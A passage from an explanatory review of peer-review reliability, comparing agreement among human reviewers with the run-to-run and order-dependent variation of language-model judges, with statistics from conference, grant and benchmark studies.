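Here f is the quality that all reviewers recognize, b is the reviewer's severity, and ε is the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. Their estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so two individual reviewers' scores should have a correlation of 1.28 / 2.79 = 0.46 before calibration and 1.28 / 2.55 = 0.50 after it.

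Cortes and Lawrence conclude from these figures that about half of the variance in a calibrated score is subjective. They consider the model's predicted correlation of 0.50 consistent with the 0.55 they observed between committees. But the prediction is for two individual reviewers. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average scores of two groups of three such reviewers should have a correlation of 0.75, so the real reviewers agreed considerably less than the model implies. Cortes and Lawrence's own simulation also overestimated agreement. It predicted that the second committee would keep about 63% of accepted papers, but the actual share was about half. The sample is small enough that this difference could be due to chance.

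One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee read each other's reviews and adjust their scores. In a model fitted to the adjusted scores, this convergence counts as independent agreement about quality. Huang's model of ICLR also uses scores from after the discussion, and it predicted less disagreement between committees of four (21.9%) than occurred in the 2021 experiment (26.6%). Huang notes that unpredictable decisions by area chairs could also explain the gap.

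Scores from before the discussion avoid this problem. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.18 across 112,180 pairs of reviews at ICLR 2026. The correlation was 0.14 in a random sample of 60 papers, which is the figure Hatzel and colleagues cite, but the difference could easily be chance. The 0.18 figure does not reflect human reviewers alone, because the number of pairs implies that it covers all 75,800 reviews, and a detector had labeled 21% of those as AI-generated.

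Hatzel and colleagues found a somewhat higher correlation, 0.26, at ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for conferences on language technology. Their data cover only papers whose authors and reviewers agreed to release the reviews, so the sample may not be typical.

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured agreement by comparing pairs of papers from the same conference, using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. They checked, for example, whether the paper with the higher score from its first-listed reviewer also had the higher score from its second-listed reviewer. The same paper scored higher in both comparisons 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

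This 61% agreement is much the same level of agreement as a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3, though the figures look very different. If scores follow a normal distribution and there are no ties, the share of pairs ranked the same way is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, so 61% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34.

### Journals and grants

Agreement between reviewers is also low at journals. In *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) combined the results of 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean ICC of 0.34 and a mean κ of 0.17. Both figures describe single reviewers, so the ICC's match with the κ of the 2021 NeurIPS committees is a coincidence. Neither the academic field nor hiding the authors' names from reviewers made a clear difference to agreement.

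The true reliability of reviewers' judgments may be lower. Bornmann and colleagues found that larger studies reported less agreement. The expected reliability was 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts and 0.34 for one of 500. They suspect that small studies get published mainly when they find high agreement. When they used a model that gives large studies more weight, the mean reliability fell to 0.23.

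Studies of grant review give similar results. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) uses 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, scored on a scale of 1 to 7. The ICC for a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) reports a single-review ICC of 0.26 for 23,414 ratings from the Austrian Science Fund. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2017) lists three more results between 0.19 and 0.23.

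Averaging scores from more reviewers improves reliability, but slowly. The Norwegian funders used an average of three to five reviews per application, which gave the mean score an ICC of 0.50 to 0.65. They would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for "good" reliability.

One exception is *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, in which Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) found very high agreement among reviewers of research proposals to the European Union. They suggest that this was partly because most of the proposals were good. Reviewers can give such proposals scores close to each other's even if they barely distinguish the better proposals from the worse ones.

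In the Norwegian data, reviewers who gave similar scores could still have a low ICC. At the Foundation Dam, reviewers' scores were on average 0.54 points from an application's mean score, the smallest gap of the four funders, yet Dam also had the lowest ICC, 0.18. The Kavli Trust had the largest gap, 1.00 points, but a higher ICC, 0.26. The likely reason is range restriction at Dam, where scores were about half as spread out as at Kavli.

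### Do reviewers agree more about weak work?

Many researchers believe that reviewers agree more easily on bad work than on good work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81% to 82% of the poorer grant applications, but for only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. The NeurIPS committees likewise disagreed with a far larger share of each other's acceptances than of each other's rejections.

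Much of this pattern follows from the low acceptance rate. When two committees disagree on a paper, one accepts it and the other rejects it. Because acceptances are rarer than rejections, these disagreements make up a larger share of acceptances. Two committees choosing papers at random at the 2021 acceptance rate would reverse 77.3% of each other's acceptances and 22.7% of each other's rejections, even with no ability to recognize bad papers.

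The scores are also inconclusive. In the grant study, reviewers' scores were further apart on the poorer applications, although these also covered a wider part of the scale. Hatzel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between reviewers' scores for rejected papers and 0.21 for accepted ones. But only 26 rejected papers had more than one review, so the true correlation for rejected papers could plausibly be anywhere between 0.02 and 0.69.

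Cortes and Lawrence compared review scores with citations seven years later. Among rejected papers, scores correlated at 0.22 with the logarithm of the citation count. Among accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. Range restriction may explain part of this difference too, since the accepted papers came mostly from the top of the scale.

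### Would the same person give the same score again?

All the figures so far compare different people's judgments. No reviewer in these studies was asked to score the same document twice, so the figures don't measure test-retest reliability.

Hesselberg and colleagues use three terms from the book *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. Level noise is a difference in severity between reviewers. Pattern noise is a reviewer's lasting reaction to particular kinds of document, such as being harsher than colleagues on quantitative proposals. Occasion noise is day-to-day variation in one person's judgment of the same document. All three reduce agreement between people, but only occasion noise reduces a person's agreement with themselves.

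We should therefore expect people to agree with themselves at least as well as they agree with others, but measuring how much better requires a second score from the same person. The 2014 calibration model includes both pattern and occasion noise in ε, which has a variance of 1.27. Test-retest reliability would be 1 if ε were all pattern noise, because reviewers would repeat every score exactly, and 0.50 if it were all occasion noise, the same as the agreement between two different reviewers after calibration.

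Memory of the first score can distort measured reliability. Suppose a reviewer's true reliability is R, and memory creates a correlation c between the errors in the two sets of scores. The correlation between the two sets is R + c(1 − R). With R = 0.5 and c = 0.4, the reviewer's reliability would appear to be 0.7. A longer wait weakens the memory, but it also gives the reviewer time to learn more about the subject and change their mind for good reasons.

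Another method is to hide a second copy of a document among many others. This is practical when people label thousands of similar files, as in lawsuits. It would rarely work in peer review, because reviewers read a few papers closely and would recognize a repeat. At NeurIPS 2014, no reviewer had more than five papers. Grant review may suit the method better, since some of the Norwegian reviewers scored more than a hundred applications.

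The closest thing to a second judgment by the same person in these studies is a survey after the 2021 experiment. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed, and received responses about 99 of the 203 papers. The chairs said in only 7% of responses that the other committee had been right. This doesn't show that they would have reached the same decision again from scratch, because they knew their first decision and, as Beygelzimer and colleagues note, people are reluctant to change an opinion once they have formed it.

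### Error or a useful difference of view?

Low agreement is not necessarily a failure. Bornmann and colleagues quote Bailar, who considers too much agreement a sign that an editor has chosen reviewers who are too similar. They also cite Langfeldt's argument that a panel may disagree because its members hold a wide range of views about what makes research valuable. For similar reasons, Baumann and colleagues argue that no automated system should write reviews unless it preserves the variety of expert opinion.

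Cortes and Lawrence also argue that if some mistakes are unavoidable, it is better for different reviewers to make different ones. If reviewers all made the same mistake, such as judging papers by their number of references, they could reject the same kind of paper every time.

Some evidence suggests that part of the disagreement comes from informed differences of opinion. Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15% more disagreement among specialists in an application's subject than among general panel members, though they had expected less. Specialists may notice more questions on which informed people differ, but they may also receive the most complex applications. Beygelzimer and colleagues summarize a separate survey of NeurIPS 2021 authors, in which co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better. They knew the papers well, so careless reading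 is an unlikely explanation.

The survey of area chairs suggests that committees reached different decisions for several reasons. In 48% of responses, the chairs described the paper as borderline and said there had been no real disagreement. In another 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision. Some of these cases involved different views about how much a contribution mattered. In others, one committee had missed an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had found, and diversity of opinion does not excuse such errors.

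Borderline papers account for a good part of the disagreement, but not all of it. Beygelzimer and colleagues used area chairs' notes to identify decisions that could have gone the other way. When they counted these near misses as agreement, disagreement fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions, though each was unanimous.

Even when every reviewer has good reasons, the outcome can depend on who reviews the paper. Hesselberg and colleagues therefore argue that funders should ask whether their decisions are stable, whatever the source of the disagreement. Wanting diverse views is also a reason to use more reviewers, because two or three people can represent only a few of the views in a field. Training reviewers to be equally strict would help much less. In the Norwegian data, removing all differences in strictness would have reduced disagreement by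 only about 1.5%.

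## Running the same model again on the same document

Researchers can easily measure a language model's test-retest reliability by sending the same request again. Models often give a different score on the second run, sometimes even at temperature 0. How often this happens depends on the model, the scoring scale and how close the documents are in quality. The studies in the previous section did not measure test-retest reliability in people.

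### Why identical requests give different scores

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists three sources of variation between runs: random sampling, rounding, and unannounced provider updates. Routing between expert subnetworks is a fourth source in models that have several of them.

Sampling is the random choice of each word. The model gives every candidate word i a number z_i, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

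p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. If the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 in the first section's example are for a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 0.84 and 0.16, and the chance that two runs match rises from 58% to 74%. At a temperature of 0.2, the chance is 97%.

Two identical requests often produce different text even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely word. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that this happens mainly because servers process several users' requests together, which can change the order in which numbers are added. The order can affect the total because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 1,230 + 4 to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the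 two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. When Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders, it got 102 different totals.

The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server handles at once. With a large batch, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a long sum between several cores and then combine their partial totals, which changes the rounding. Users cannot see or control how many other requests arrive at the same moment, so the variation looks random to them.

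Thinking Machines repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. It rejects the common explanation that a language model's answers vary between runs because the processor's cores finish in an unpredictable order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would also give the same answers both times.

Most rounding differences don't affect the text, because they don't change which word is most likely. But when two words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word. Thinking Machines sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. According to *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, a blog post about this test, the answers first diverged at the 103rd token (a word or piece of a word). With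 software that adds numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

A model that writes a full review before its score should be more vulnerable to rounding differences than one that gives only a score. If rounding had a 0.1% chance of changing any given word, a 500-word review would have a 39% chance of at least one change. Many of the altered reviews would still end in the same score.

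Reusing stored calculations can have a similar effect. SGLang, a popular program for running language models, saves its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) lists this cache and changing batches as reasons SGLang's output varied even at temperature 0.

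Many large models also divide part of their calculation among subnetworks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one processes the token, and this may change the result by much more than a rounding error. Some systems also limit how many tokens from each batch an expert can process, so another user's request in the same batch can change which expert processes a token. None of the rerun studies below measured how much routing contributes to differences between runs.

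Finally, the provider can change the system behind a model's name. An undated name may point to a new version from one day to the next. A dated name usually fixes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but not the hardware and software that run it. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) cites a warning in Anthropic's documentation that such changes can slightly alter a model's behavior.

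### What temperature 0 fixes and what it leaves

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random choice of words but not the variation caused by rounding, routing or changes at the provider. This setting is also not always available. Zhu and Zhang found a provider that accepted only a temperature of 0.6.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, compared repeated verdicts at temperature 1 and temperature 0. Two small OpenAI models read two answers to each of 29 tasks, including writing, coding and math problems, and chose the better answer or declared a tie. Each model judged every pair 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0. The flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the model's most common verdict on that pair.

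| Model | Flip rate at temperature 1 | Flip rate at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, the average flip rate was 13.6%. Yagubyan concludes that about one verdict in seven would change on a rerun, but this is probably too low because the flip rate compares each run with the majority verdict, and two runs disagree with each other more often. If one answer wins 86% of the runs, two runs pick different winners with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%.

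The flip rates at temperature 0, on the other hand, may overstate the effect of rounding. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so the requests were not identical, and a model that favors whichever answer comes first will change its verdict when the order changes. A strong preference for one position would produce the 50% flip rate that GPT-4.1-mini had on one task at temperature 0. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to batching and rounding, but the experiment cannot separate these from the effect of order.

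Removing the randomness also hides how close a decision was. At temperature 0, the paper in the first section that got a 6 on some runs and a 4 on others gets a 6 every time, and so does a paper that would get a 6 in 95% of sampled runs.

A more repeatable answer is not necessarily more accurate. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) asked three open-weight models to judge whether summaries were factually consistent with their source articles. With sampling off, accuracy against human labels was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower than in an average run with sampling. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling hurts performance, but the drops were no larger than the usual variation between runs, so the evidence for harm is weak. There was no sign of a benefit either, whereas a majority vote over three sampled runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

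*A validity-guided workflow* recommends that researchers who test repeatability also find out whether the provider stores answers. If the provider returned a saved answer to a repeated request, the model would look perfectly consistent even though it had judged the document only once. A similar problem occurs when human raters remember their first score.

### Steady averages, changing scores

Hatzel and colleagues ran four open-weight models three times on each of 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, using five prompts and a temperature of 1. They compared the models' overall scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the average human score for each paper. The models' average error hardly changed between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 points. Yet 40.5% of papers, averaged over all models and prompts, did not get the same score in all three runs. For 22.1%, the highest and lowest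 scores were more than half a point apart.

Both results can hold because the average error combines hundreds of papers, and changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a rerun randomly changes the error on each paper by a typical 0.3 points, the average over 984 papers would change by only about 0.3 / √984, or 0.01. Some changes in score don't affect the error at all. If human reviewers gave a paper 2.5 on average, a model that scores it 2 in one run and 3 in the next is wrong by half a point both times. A single run is therefore enough to measure how well a model does across a whole conference, but not to give a reliable score for one paper.

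The 40.5% is not directly comparable with the 6% to 38% of ratings that changed in the ICLR experiment by Leysen and colleagues, because three runs have more opportunities to differ than two. When two of three runs agree and the third does not, two of the three pairs disagree, so 40.5% for three runs corresponds to at least 27% for two.

The models varied widely. The table shows averages over the five prompts.

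| Model | Papers whose score changed | Papers whose score changed by more than 0.5 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 17% | 10% | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 24% | 7% | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 51% | 28% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.6 (35B) | 69% | 43% | 0.74 |

Repeatability did not predict accuracy here. Llama repeated its scores most often, but its scores were furthest from the human reviewers', while the two models whose scores changed most had the smallest errors. Low error is also easy to achieve. A rule that gives every paper 2.5 never changes its score and has an average error of 0.68, lower than that of any model in the table.

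The rating scale also affects these figures. Under a prompt that allowed only whole numbers, 60.8% of Qwen3.6's scores changed, all by at least a full point. With the shortest prompt, which did not require whole numbers, 84.7% changed, but only 33.7% changed by more than half a point. Reporting only how many scores changed can therefore make a finer scale look less reliable, even if the typical change is smaller.

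Hatzel and colleagues also had Qwen3.6 review the same unedited papers repeatedly, as a control for an editing experiment described in a later section. After ten more rounds, the score was lower than the first for 28% of papers, higher for 27% and unchanged for 45%. The average score barely changed.

Haldar and Hockenmaier also found steady averages but changing individual judgments. Accuracy on the summaries varied by only about 0.3 percentage points between runs for Qwen 3 and 0.5 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. But Krippendorff's α across three runs of the same model was 0.79 for Qwen 3, 0.63 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.33 for Llama 3.1. When the models chose the better of two chatbot conversations or declared a tie, α fell to 0.56, 0.51 and 0.27. Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of these comparisons.

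The researchers also tried up to ten runs and found that α stayed about the same. This is expected, because α measures the typical disagreement between single runs. Extra runs make the estimate of α more precise but do not make the model more consistent.

### Most flips come from close calls

The flip rate in Yagubyan's study averaged 13.6% but varied widely between tasks. The median was only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, and each model gave the same verdict in all 50 runs on about three tasks in ten. On another eight tasks, each model's flip rate was above 20%. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers that were close in quality, so flips would probably be rarer in a more varied set.

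Because of this unevenness, it takes more runs to get a stable verdict. If every task had a flip rate of 13.6% and only two possible verdicts, the majority of three runs would match the model's usual verdict 95% of the time. In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 runs to reach 95% on average. Extra runs are wasted on easy tasks and improve agreement only slowly on tasks where the model is almost evenly split. On the 15 most changeable tasks, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%.

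The two models also scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 10, again 50 times. These scores do not depend on the order of the answers. The ICC for a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, which Yagubyan describes as "poor to moderate" reliability.

Range restriction makes these ICCs hard to apply to other documents, since the answers averaged about 9.3 or 9.4 out of 10. Across both models, the variance between runs was 0.36, a typical error of 0.6 points, and the variance between answers was about 0.44. If the models scored documents as varied as the mixed pile of papers in the first section, whose true scores had a variance of 4, the same noise would give a reliability of 4 / 4.36, or 0.92. The actual reliability might be lower, because scores in the middle of the scale have more room to vary between runs than scores near the top.

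### Six grant proposals in many versions

The same question arises for a study of grant review that found even lower ICCs. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, used six real applications to EPSRC, a British research funder. They devised 42 alterations, each introducing a flaw such as an inflated budget, a missing team member or a mismatch with the funding call. GPT-OSS-20B then scored the originals and altered versions from 1 to 6.

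The researchers tried three ways of reviewing. In the simplest, the model read the whole proposal at once. In another, it reviewed four groups of sections separately. In the most expensive, called the "council", it wrote reviews as five different experts, ranked the reviews, and combined them into one verdict.

| Method | Variance between versions | Variance between runs | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
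| Whole proposal | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Section by section | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Council | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.11 |

Almost all the documents were copies of six proposals, each with a single flaw added, and the reviews identified only about 21% of the flaws. The resulting range restriction lowers the ICC, so a value of 0.14 does not mean that the model would rank a funder's real applications almost at random.

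Section-by-section review had a higher ICC mostly because it separated the versions more, and partly because its scores had less noise. With its own wider spread of scores between versions but the noise of the whole-proposal method, its ICC would have been 0.49 / 1.29, or 0.38. With its own noise but the whole-proposal method's narrower spread, it would have been 0.13 / 0.62, or 0.21. The similarity of the versions does not explain the difference, because all three methods covered the same material.

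The noise was also large in absolute terms. A variance of 0.80 means a typical error of 0.9 points on a six-point scale, and two runs on the same document would differ by about one point on average. If the applications' true scores had a standard deviation of one point, the ICC for reading the whole proposal would rise from 0.14 to 1 / 1.80, or 0.56. To reach 0.75, the standard deviation would have to be about 1.5 points, which is large for a scale from 1 to 6. The very low ICCs are therefore due in large part to the versions being nearly identical, but a single run would probably still be unreliable on a more varied set of applications.

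Thorne and colleagues ran the model on their own isolated machines to protect the applicants' data, so other customers' requests and unannounced updates could not have caused the noise. Most of it probably comes from sampling.

### An audit of commercial models

Zhu and Zhang set out to study how well a model can predict whether a partly written solution will be correct. Before collecting any data, they set the level of repeatability the model had to reach. The model fell short twice, so they published an investigation of the failures instead. Their two headline figures, 0.40 for repeats close together and 0.78 for repeats a day later, come from different tasks and measure different things, so they don't show that the model became more consistent overnight.

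Zhu and Zhang had Qwen3.7-plus read part of a solution to an arithmetic problem and estimate the probability that the final answer was correct. They used these estimates to rank four solutions to the same problem, then repeated the procedure within the same session. The median rank correlation between the two runs was 0.40, far below the required 0.90, even though the temperature was 0.

The estimates barely changed between repeats, with a median difference of 0.007. The rankings changed because the four solutions were almost tied. In a typical group, the two closest estimates differed by less than a billionth, and 12 of the 32 groups contained exact ties. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all correct or all wrong, so they had no correct order. Even when Zhu and Zhang simulated averaging up to 500 answers per estimate, the rankings never met the requirement in 500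 simulations. A correlation of 0.40 under these conditions is weak evidence of how a model would rank papers of clearly different quality.

In the second test, the model ranked ten solutions directly in each of 100 requests, and Zhu and Zhang resent the same requests at least 24 hours later. The 0.78 is the share of requests for which all ten solutions came back in the same order, not a correlation. The required share was 99%.

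A ranking of ten counts as changed if even two neighbors swap places, and 11 of the 22 changed rankings differed by only one such swap. The model's first choice stayed the same in 95 of the 100 cases. Of the 4,500 pairs of solutions in these rankings, 98.6% kept their order, which corresponds to an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.97. The same data could therefore support a claim of 78%, 95% or almost 99% consistency. The 95% figure is the relevant one for a conference that accepts only the top paper. A funder that funds proposals in rank order is mainly concerned with swaps near the cutoff.

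Waiting a day between runs made almost no difference. Zhu and Zhang repeated the 100 requests five times on each of two days. Two runs from the same day typically gave the same full ranking in 80.5% of cases, compared with 80.0% for runs from different days. A second round over five days gave 81.5% and 81.0%, respectively. Nearly all of the variation was therefore already present between runs on the same day. These results do not rule out disruptive updates at other times, because the tests covered only a few days and used a dated version of the model. Shifts between model versions are a separate problem, discussed in the section on generalizability theory.

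Zhu and Zhang found this variation in models from four providers. When they sent the same requests repeatedly, same-day runs typically matched in 74% of cases for Mistral, 78% for Qwen, 85% for OpenAI and 88% for DeepSeek. Some providers attach a code to each response, called a system fingerprint, to identify the setup that produced it, but this was little help in predicting which answers would match. Mistral and Qwen did not return one. DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, although its rankings did. OpenAI's took 19 different values in one day, and answers that shared a fingerprint agreed no better than answers that did not.

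The best evidence about the cause comes from an experiment by Zhu and Zhang, who ran an open-weight model on a private server with software designed to keep rounding independent of batch size. When the server handled nothing else, repeated rankings matched in 98.7% of cases, excluding malformed replies. With eight other streams of requests running, the figure fell to 89.3%, close to the levels at the commercial providers. Heavy load alone can therefore cause this much variation, although the experiment does not prove that it is the cause at the providers. The experiment also shows that such software does not guarantee identical answers in every setup, despite the perfect result in Thinking Machines' test.

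In a final test, Zhu and Zhang compared repeatability with accuracy by having a model rank sets of ten solutions, four times each. In each set, one solution was correct and nine contained a planted arithmetic error. The model ranked the correct solution above a flawed one in 88% of 3,060 comparisons. The order changed between runs for only 19 of the 765 pairs, or 2.5%, so the model must have repeated most of its mistakes in all four runs. When the planted error made an answer off by one, and that was a large relative difference, the model ranked the flawed solution higher two times out of three.

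## Changing the order of what the model reads

A model that repeats its verdicts almost perfectly when given the same prompt can still change many of them when it reads the same documents in a different order. Position bias is a preference for an item because of its place in the prompt. Researchers have mostly studied it in comparisons of two documents, but it also occurs when a model grades documents in a batch or uses a rubric, where the order of the scores and criteria can affect the verdict.

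### The swap test

A user who asks a model which of two papers is better has to put one of them first. The swap test checks whether this choice affects the answer:

1. Ask the model to compare the papers with A first and B second.
2. Ask again in a fresh request, with B first and A second.
3. Check whether the two verdicts name the same paper or the same position.
4. Repeat for many pairs, and count how often the first position wins both times and how often the second does.

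The two counts in step 4 show the direction of the bias. In a test on summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second, in both orders, 794 times, and whichever came first only once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the counts were 68 and 38, a much weaker preference for the second.

Some judges return a margin instead of a winner. *AgentLens* (2026) splits it into two parts. If s(A,B) is the margin in favor of A when A comes first, and s(B,A) is the margin in favor of B when B comes first, then

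quality difference = (s(A,B) − s(B,A)) / 2

order effect = (s(A,B) + s(B,A)) / 2

If document A wins by 3 points when it comes first and document B wins by 1 point when it comes first, A is better by 1 point and being read first adds 2 points to a document's margin.

A verdict that changes after a swap might also have changed on a rerun in the same order. The tester needs at least two runs in each order to separate the effect of order from random variation. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of papers. It always picks the better paper in 54 pairs, always picks the paper listed first in 14, and picks at random in 32.

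| Type of pair | Pairs | Changed by a rerun | Changed by a swap | First position wins both | Second position wins both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the first paper | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Random | 32 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 16 | 30 | 22 | 8 |

The tester sees only the totals. A swap changes 30 verdicts and a rerun changes 16, so order accounts for the extra 14. The net preference for the first position is also 14 (22 − 8), because random changes are equally likely to favor either position and so cancel out.

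The excess and the net preference can differ when position influences the verdict without deciding it. Let a be the probability that the model picks paper A when A comes first, and b the probability that it picks A when A comes second. The excess is the average of (a − b)² over all pairs, and the net preference is the average of a − b. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4 for every pair, the excess is 4% but the net preference is 20%. The net preference can also be zero when the model favors the first paper in some pairs and the second in others, so both measures are worth reporting.

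Rerunning the model with the papers in a fixed order would not reveal the bias in this example, because the 14 pairs decided by position would get the same verdict every time. Such a bias counts as part of the true score, so a model that always picks the first paper has perfect test-retest reliability. Yagubyan's experiment has the opposite problem, because shuffling the order between runs mixed position bias with random variation.

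*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran two judges ten times on answers from a pair of models, then repeated this with the answers swapped. One judge's flip rate was about 2.9% in both orders, and the same model won overall every time. The study concludes that this rules out position bias for this pair, but a biased judge can also have equal flip rates, as in the example above, where a rerun changes 16 verdicts in either order. The consistent overall result shows only that any bias was too small to outweigh the difference in quality between the two models.

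### Repeatable but biased judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges of paired chatbot answers and collected about 541,000 judgments at temperature 0. The pairs came from three benchmarks: MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons with verdicts from human experts), JudgeBench (350 pairs labeled for objective correctness) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer).

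The researchers measured test-retest reliability and the effect of a swap for 17 of the judges. The table shows four of them.

| Judge | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Changed by a swap, MT-Bench | Changed by a swap, JudgeBench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.125 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 13.7% | 19.6% | 0.013 |
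| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.004 |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest test-retest reliability of all 17 judges and also the strongest position bias. Norman and colleagues call this combination, with reliability above 0.95 and bias above 0.10, the "consistency–bias paradox".

The study's reliability figures fit its other results only if they are plain agreement between runs, rather than Krippendorff's α as the study describes them. If so, a rerun changed 0.8% of Qwen's verdicts and swapping the order changed 18.9%, so nearly all of the changes after a swap came from the order. For GPT-5.4-mini, a rerun changed 11.1% and a swap 13.7%, so most of the changes after a swap were probably random. Claude Opus 4.6 changed about as many verdicts on a rerun as after a swap.

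The position bias figures are harder to interpret. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the answer in position A, over both orders. But if swapping the order changes 18.9% of verdicts, that distance can be at most 9.5 points, and the reported figure is 19.2. The way the study counts ties may explain the difference. The contrast between reruns and swaps doesn't depend on this measure.

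The study's other main finding is that κ on MT-Bench was 33.8 to 41.3 points below raw agreement for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, agreed with the human experts 84.9% of the time but had a κ of 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third for the three possible verdicts (A, B or tie). But correcting 84.9% for chance agreement at that rate would only lower it to a κ of 0.77. The raw figure also leaves out comparisons that the humans called ties, while κ apparently includes them. A κ of 0.511 implies about 67% agreement on all comparisons, so about half the gap comes from the ties and half from the correction for chance.

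A fixed order can also spoil a benchmark. RewardBench's standard setup for this kind of test always puts the preferred answer in position A, so a judge that always answers "A" gets a perfect score. κ is 0 for every judge in this setup because the human label never varies. After Norman and colleagues randomized the positions, κ ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

They also switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering. The results may also not apply to papers or grant proposals, which are usually much longer than chatbot answers.

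### Research proposals and essays

Position bias can be much stronger when the documents are nearly identical. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) wrote up experiments from published machine learning papers as proposals of about 1,050 words, then made a second version of each with a methodological flaw that typically changed only 2% of the text. For each of 1,858 proposals, models saw the two versions in both orders and had to pick the sounder one each time.

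Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound version about 66% of the time when it saw a pair in a single order, but it chose correctly in both orders for only 43% of pairs. Its verdict changed with the order for about 47% of pairs, compared with 3.8% on MT-Bench. These pairs were closer in quality than those in MT-Bench, and the researchers had removed many that were easy for models. The strongest models they tested, Fable 5 and Opus 5, chose correctly in both orders for 78% to 79% of pairs.

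Each model judged each order only once, so some of these changes were probably random. But when a model was right in only one order, the sound version often came first in that order, which chance would not explain. When a model chose the sound version in one order and the flawed version in the other, its reasoning for the correct choice usually identified the planted flaw. Opus 4.6's reasoning did so in 92% of these cases.

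Real papers usually differ more than these pairs. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) found that verdicts on two papers were more consistent across both reading orders when the papers' review scores were further apart, though the relationship was weak.

For student essays, the effect of order depends heavily on the model. In *LCES*, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) asked five models to choose the better of two essays or call a tie. Reversing the order changed 10.4% of GPT-4o's verdicts on essays by American school students and 17.0% on essays from an English test for non-native speakers. For Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, the figures were 42.8% and 51.4%. The temperature was 0.1, so random variation probably explains little of this, but the study included no reruns to check.

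### Batches, rubrics and long documents

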